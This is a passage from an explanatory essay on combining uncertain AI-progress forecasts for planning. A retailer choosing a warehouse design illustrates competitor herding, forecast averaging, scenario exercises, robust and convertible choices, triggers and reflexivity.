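The survey also tested firms' predictions about their own staffing. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39%. American firms have recently been about right when the Census Bureau asked whether they would be using AI in six months, so firms seem to predict their own adoption of AI better than its effects. A government that plans retraining around companies' announced job cuts should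 allow for this tendency to overpredict cuts.

### When AI developers watch each other

The retailer may also look at the companies that make AI and naturally conclude from their enormous spending on data centres that they know something about where AI is heading. Sarma and colleagues count this spending among the signals with predictive value because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game".

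Developers also compete with one another, which changes what we can infer from their bets. Suppose a developer can spend $50 billion on data centres. If very capable AI arrives within five years, and no rival has made the same investment, the data centres will earn $200 billion. The developer should spend if it thinks the chance of the AI arriving in that time is above 50/200, or 25%. Now suppose a rival has already spent the money. If the AI arrives, the two would share the new market, so the developer would earn only $100 billion from it. But without the data centres, it would also lose $400 billion of its existing business to the rival. Spending is now worth $500 billion if the AI arrives, so it makes sense at any chance above 10%.

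The developer's opinion of the technology is the same in both cases. An outsider who sees the spending can infer only that the developer puts the chance above 10%. If four more developers follow, each also needed only a modest chance to justify the cost, and they probably based their opinions on much the same research. By the formula above, five developers with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent ones.

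The amounts in this example are invented. It is hard to measure how much of the real spending responds to rivals, because a developer acting on its own optimism would build the same data centres. Ju found that pressure from rivals raises AI investment among listed companies generally, and cites the chipmaker Nvidia, which writes in its filings that it will keep adding AI features to "further extend our leadership position". This shows that leading companies also respond to competition, but not how strongly.

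Developers do have information that outsiders lack, including results from unreleased models. More importantly, their spending adds computing power, which is one of the main causes of progress in the models discussed earlier, and it does so even when a developer builds a data centre out of fear. A planner can therefore use the spending to estimate how much computing power there will be in 2030, while giving it little weight as expert opinion that very capable AI is near. The developers' shared motives also make the spending less stable. If one large developer cut its budget, the others would have less reason to keep spending, and growth could slow across the industry within a year or two.

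### When copying pays

Despite these problems, copying can be the right decision for the firm that does it. In the cascade model, a retailer that trusts its own trial is right 60% of the time, and one that joins a cascade is right 63% of the time. If a trial costs $200,000, the copier saves that money and is slightly more likely to be right. Copying harms later firms, which learn nothing from the copier's choice. A retailer's own trial is therefore worth paying for only if it would be considerably better than its rivals' trials or would answer a different question, such as whether the robots can handle its own oranges.

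Whether copying competitors helps a firm also seems to depend on its *absorptive capacity*, the ability to recognise and use outside knowledge. Masi and colleagues found that following peers' AI hiring did not, on its own, reliably bring in more capital. But for a company that normally attracted $1 million of equity investment a year, it was associated with about $630,000 more if the company was near centres of AI research and had many scientists and engineers, and about $510,000 less if it was near such centres but lacked those staff.

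I would not rely on the amounts. The paper was not peer-reviewed, and its outcome is not profit but money raised from investors, who may be following the crowd themselves. *Herding Toward AI*, a conference abstract by the same team (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), also reports a gain of $630,000 but measures copying from employees' skills. The longer paper attributes the gain to job advertisements and finds none from employees' skills. The general idea is still plausible. A rival with forty maintenance engineers can get a robot working again in an hour, while a retailer that buys the same robot but has to call the supplier may wait until the next day.

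Whether firms follow competitors also depends on what they are unsure about. Ameye, Bughin and van Zeebroeck (2023), in *How uncertainty shapes herding in the corporate use of artificial intelligence technology*, found that firms were more likely to use AI when others did. This effect was weaker when firms did not know what to use AI for, but firms unsure only about the returns still tended to follow others. That makes sense, because a rival's purchase can be a hint that a tool pays, but the hint is of little use to a firm that doesn't know what it would do with the tool.

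Warehouse robots belong to the second case. Retailers know what a picking robot is for but can't be sure what it will save, so we should expect them to copy each other in buying robots more readily than in buying, say, an AI system for strategic planning. A retailer can learn more from its rivals' robot purchases, but it also has more reason to suspect that those rivals learned from each other.

### What to record instead of announcements

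A better record of competitors concentrates on what happens after the purchase, when a firm has evidence of its own.

| What to record | What the retailer would look for | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals | A rival orders more robots after two years of use | A long contract, or a manager unwilling to admit a mistake |
| Depth of use | The share of orders that robots pick, and at how many sites | Figures from one showcase warehouse |
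| Withdrawals | Robots disappear from reports, job advertisements or buildings | A rival may replace them with a better model |
| Results | Cost per order, errors, deliveries per employee | Changes in wages, product range or order size |

Renewals partly undo the damage done by copying. Suppose a rival that has used robots for two years would buy more with probability 0.9 if they are profitable and 0.3 if they aren't. If a retailer starts with a 50% estimate that robots are profitable, a repeat order raises it to 75%, and a decision not to reorder lowers it to 12.5%. This holds even if the rival's first purchase was pure imitation.

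Withdrawals are easy to miss because companies rarely publicize them as much as launches. Ivanova recalls that McDonald's tried AI ordering at its drive-throughs for three years, then gave up after mistakes such as adding 260 Chicken McNuggets to one customer's order. A list of adopters that included McDonald's in the first year and was never rechecked would now be out of date. Dating each rival's entry and setting a reminder to check it again after a year avoids this.

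Repeat orders are better evidence than first orders, but they come two years later, and by then a rival's warehouse may already be open. The retailer can treat first orders as an early warning and spend a little on preparing a floor plan or booking a trial, then wait for renewals and results before it commits to the building. If it can't wait that long, it can ask its trade association to collect members' trial results and publish them without names, which would recover some of the information lost in a cascade.

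## How can uncertain forecasts be combined and used in a plan?

A retailer that cannot wait for its rivals' results has to choose a building using the forecasts it already has, and those forecasts will disagree. It can average them into one, or keep them separate and look for a plan that would work under most of them.

### Averaging a fast and a slow forecast

Suppose two engineers, Nadia and Erik, forecast when companies will be able to buy a robot that picks nine out of ten items at a lower cost than a human picker. Nadia follows AI research and expects it soon, while Erik has spent twenty years installing warehouse machinery and expects it later.

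| Chance that the robot is on sale by the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Erik | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 11% | 28% | 45% | 55% |

Statisticians call the bottom row a *mixture* of the two forecasts. It is what the retailer should believe if it trusts the two engineers equally.

Averaging helps because of how forecasts are scored. If the robot is on sale by 2032, Nadia's penalty under the Brier score is 0.04 and Erik's is 0.81, an average of 0.425, while the pooled forecast of 45% has a penalty of 0.30. If it is not, their average penalty is 0.325 and the pooled forecast's is 0.20. In both cases, pooling lowers the penalty by about 0.12, which is the square of half the gap between their forecasts (0.35²). If both engineers had said 45%, pooling would have made no difference. On any single question, one of the two will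 beat the pooled forecast, but nobody knows beforehand which one. Over many questions, the pooled forecast can beat both if they make different mistakes.

The average also hides the engineers' disagreement. It reaches 50% at the end of 2033, although each engineer sees only about a 5% chance that the robot will first go on sale that year. A retailer that planned for 2033 would be using a date that neither expects. Averaging dates is no better, because if Erik's median is 2046, the midpoint between his and Nadia's is 2038, by which time Nadia thinks the robot will have been on sale for years.

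An example in *Forecasting*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, has the same problem. One method suggests three to four years between major breakthroughs, another suggests one and a half to two, and a combined model might predict two to three years with a wider range. That is roughly the average of the two estimates, but both ranges, taken literally, exclude a gap between two and three years.

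### Forecasters who use the same evidence

Most published AI forecasts are less independent than Nadia's and Erik's. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as a real signal because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved the same way. They also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. That possibility makes the agreement weaker evidence. METR's task horizon feeds into the AI Futures Project's model and several of the scenario exercises described below, and people who answer surveys or trade in markets can see the same results. If performance on METR's tasks overstates what AI can do at work, many of these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

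By the formula in the last section, twenty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent forecasters. The retailer would therefore gain more from a forecast based on different evidence, such as a test on its own goods, than from a tenth forecast based on METR's data.

Weighting forecasters by skill is hard this far ahead. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much AI researchers' knowledge of the technology should count against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Equal weights are a reasonable start, but the retailer should check how much the result depends on them. If it trusts Nadia three times as much as Erik, the 45% rises to 63%. If it trusts Erik three times as much as Nadia, it falls to 28%. The choice of weights matters only if the decision would change somewhere between those two figures.

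### Writing several futures

Scenario planning keeps the forecasts separate. Planners choose the uncertainties that matter most, write a few consistent stories about how these could turn out, and test a decision against each story.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) shows how to combine uncertainties into scenarios. For the first set, made in 2023, the office and more than 70 experts chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and how widely people would use it. They gave each one two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 update has a sixth uncertainty because the office separated the use of AI from its effect on jobs.

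The new stories range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows after 2028, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. Their assumptions about robots are the most useful part for the retailer. If progress slows, robots do precise, repetitive work in controlled places such as factories. If progress continues, they cope with some variable conditions but remain uncommon outside industry. They handle complex tasks in changing surroundings across many industries only if progress takes off. The retailer's oranges would probably still need a human picker in 2030 in at least the two futures that resemble Slow Burn, where capability stays lowest.

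Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD. The scenarios differ only in AI capability, with progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating. They are not given probabilities. The nine experts interviewed for the paper mostly expected something between slower and continued progress but thought a much wider range was plausible. One variant, Digital-Only AI, is close to what Erik expects, with rapid progress in computer-based tasks and much less in the physical world.

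*AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, follows a single story, with dates, in which AI takes over AI research, so that readers can picture very fast progress in detail. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is written for companies and draws on input from a group of chief strategy officers.

| Exercise | Written for | Futures | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|---|
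| AI 2027 | Readers who want to picture very fast progress | One main story | It concentrates on a single path |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Governments | Four, with eight variants | AI capability |
| Government Office for Science | British officials testing policies | Five | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs and international cooperation |
| World Economic Forum | Company strategists | Four | AI progress and the supply of skills |

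Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) also consulted experts and systematically combined uncertainties to write the five scenarios in *Advanced AI*. Their institute, the Centre for Future Generations, borrowed from the oil company Shell's energy scenarios, which pair stories with numerical models.

These exercises overlap in their sources and contributors, so their similar ranges are not independent confirmation. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which therefore shares their range from stalled to accelerating progress. Hobbs and colleagues thank that report's writing team for its input, and the Government Office for Science lists Hamish Hobbs among its outside experts.

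### What is wrong with scenarios?

Vivid detail can make a story seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those who read about a break together with a Russian invasion of Poland gave it a higher probability than those who read about a break alone, although the combination cannot be more likely than the break itself. A story with six steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has a 26% chance of coming true in full (0.8⁶).

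Scenario writers say they are not predicting anything. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate likelihoods and wants its scenarios to stretch officials' assumptions. Sarma and colleagues compare AI scenarios with military planning, in which governments prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Planning without probabilities works when preparation costs little compared with the disaster. A retailer choosing between buildings cannot prepare fully for every scenario, so it needs at least rough probabilities. Without them, it may give the most memorable scenario too much weight.

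Broad scenarios are also hard to prove wrong. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of all five of its scenarios, so almost any outcome would fit the set. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true but easier to check. The AI Futures Project could grade *AI 2027* because it contained dates and numbers. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that in their stalled scenario the task horizon would level off at about 4.6 hours on METR's old tasks or seven on its new ones, twice the longest then measured. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month of their paper. Progress could still stall, but probably at a higher level than they described.

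Users can also weaken the method by leaving out futures they find unlikely. When the British health department adapted the government's scenarios, it assumed that AI would become advanced and kept only the three scenarios with the most capable systems. It argued that the important question was how the health system would use such AI, but as a result it did not test its plans against a slowdown in AI progress.

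### A choice that survives both forecasts

The retailer could also design a third kind of warehouse, in which people do the picking at first but the floor, power supply and spacing allow for robots later. Suppose these features cost $3 million now and installing the robots later would cost another $5 million. Refitting an ordinary warehouse would cost $20 million, and a warehouse built for robots would waste $15 million if the robots never arrived. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much more each design would cost than the best choice in hindsight.

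| Design | Robot on sale by 2032 | Robot not on sale by 2032 | Average at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For people | 20 | 0 | 9.0 |
| For robots | 0 | 15 | 8.3 |
| Convertible | 8 | 3 | 5.3 |

At Nadia's 80% the robot warehouse is cheapest on average, and at Erik's 10% the ordinary one is. The convertible warehouse is never the best choice in hindsight, but it has the lowest average cost for any probability between 20% and 60%, and its worst outcome is the least bad of the three. The retailer therefore only has to decide whether the chance lies in that range, not whether it is 35% or 50%. Weighting Nadia's opinion three to one gives 63%, which would narrowly tip the decision towards the robot warehouse.

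Sarma and colleagues call such choices robust across scenarios, and distinguish them from timeline-contingent ones, which make sense only if AI arrives early or only if it arrives late. Their robust choices for governments include hiring technical experts and building the means to test AI systems. They say the harm could be severe and obvious if powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared. They also say that early rules can burden small firms and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions this prevents. They add that a planner who points to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. The convertible warehouse doesn't have this problem because its extra cost is known and limited.

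### What waiting is worth

The retailer could also postpone the decision. Suppose it rents space until 2028 and then checks whether any supplier's robot can reliably pick half of its goods. Nadia gives this a 70% chance and Erik 10%. If it happens, Nadia has probably understood the technology better, and her weight in the average rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

The pooled chance of a working robot by 2032 then rises from 45% to 71%, and the retailer should build for robots. If it does not happen, Nadia's weight falls to 25% and the pooled chance to 28%, and the convertible design is best. This assumes that the result changes only how much the retailer trusts each engineer. The expected extra cost, averaged over the two cases, is $4.35 million, compared with $5.25 million for choosing today. Waiting is therefore worth at most $0.9 million, and two years of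 rent could easily cost more.

Without the convertible design, the same wait would be worth about $3.2 million, because a retailer that didn't wait would have to commit to people or robots. With a convertible building, it can go ahead and leave part of the decision for later. Information is worth most to planners without that option, such as a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train.

### Triggers

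A planner who puts off part of a decision needs to know when to come back to it. A *trigger* is an observable event, chosen in advance, that prompts planners to revise a plan. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers. For example, they say planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

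Both example triggers would be hard to observe. METR cannot yet reliably measure tasks longer than 16 hours, and the best data on automated research belong to the laboratories. A useful trigger needs a measurement that the planner can obtain and that still works at the threshold.

Sarma and colleagues also caution against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. When a threshold is crossed, people argue about what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. A trigger can avoid much of this difficulty if it commits the planner to a review and leaves the response open.

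Different decisions also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what AI can demonstrably do, because a system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable changes in jobs and wages. But a government needs years to pass laws and expand training, so it has to build the capacity to help before those changes appear, and use them only to decide how much of that capacity to activate.

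### The retailer's plan to 2033

The retailer finalizes the warehouse design in 2027 and opens the warehouse in 2028. Installing robots takes two years, so the retailer must decide by 2031 whether to have them working there in 2033. Until it decides, it tracks one indicator from each of five methods.

| Indicator | Method | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance, from an anonymous panel, of a working robot by 2032 | Expert judgement | Above 60% or below 20% before building starts | Switch to the robot design or the ordinary one |
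| Robot's cost per item compared with a person's | Price trend | 1.2 times or less | Ask suppliers for firm quotes |
| Share of 300 of its own goods that a robot picks unaided | Testing | 90% in two half-yearly tests running | Convert one aisle |
| Similar rivals that reorder after two years of use | Competitor monitoring | Two, with different suppliers | Visit both and review the plan |
| Comparable warehouses that use picking robots | Adoption curve | 10% | Check suppliers' waiting lists |

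The thresholds in the first row come from the costs of the three designs. The price threshold depends on how long the retailer needs to respond. If robots get about 10% cheaper each year and installation takes two years, the retailer should start preparing when a robot still costs about 1.2 times as much as a person. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a two-year price forecast based on six yearly changes is typically off by about 25%, so the retailer asks for quotes but does not yet order.

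Requiring two successful tests reduces false alarms but adds a delay of six months. If a robot that is not ready would pass one test in five by luck, it would pass two in a row only about one time in 25, as long as the tests use different goods. The retailer will convert the whole building only after a successful test and only if the cost is low enough, because both are evidence about its own warehouse. Rivals' purchases lead only to a review, since the rivals may be copying each other.

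Some parts of the plan make sense whatever happens. Maintenance technicians, for example, can look after conveyors now and robots later. The retailer should also test the plan against shocks, which the Government Office for Science groups into policies that fail, trends that stop and events that nobody expected. If the only supplier of suitable robots went bankrupt, a floor built to that company's specifications would lose much of its value. Designing the floor for several suppliers' machines reduces this risk.

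### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts affect investment, as Moore's observation did once chipmakers planned around it, but the plan treats the arrival of robots as independent of forecasts.

Investors' belief in a forecast can change how accurate it is. Suppose the chance of a working robot by 2032 is 20% if investors think it has no chance, and rises by five points for every ten points of probability they give it. If they believe a forecast of 80%, the true chance becomes 60%. If they believe 10%, it becomes 25%. Only a forecast of 40% matches the chance it creates. Now suppose instead that investors pay for a robot factory only if they think the chance is above 50%, and that the factory raises the chance from 20% to 70%. Then 20% and 70% are both correct forecasts if investors believe them, and forecasters cannot tell which will be correct by studying the robots.

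Reflexivity, as this effect is known, also makes it easy to count some evidence twice. For example, investors may spend because they believe a forecast, and forecasters may then treat that spending as independent confirmation of it.

A warning can also lead people to prevent what it describes. In the British government's Transformation Economy scenario, AI pushes unemployment to recession levels by 2030. The Government Office for Science left out any new government action so that officials could test their policies against the scenarios. If ministers respond with successful policies and unemployment stays low, the warning may look like a false alarm. Forecasters can reduce the confusion by stating what they assumed, in this case no new government action.

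The office also recommends *backcasting*, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. One small retailer could not do this for robots, because its orders would not change what suppliers develop, but a trade association could. If fifty retailers jointly promised to buy a robot that could pick loose fruit, suppliers would have a reason to build one and Erik would have a reason to move his date.
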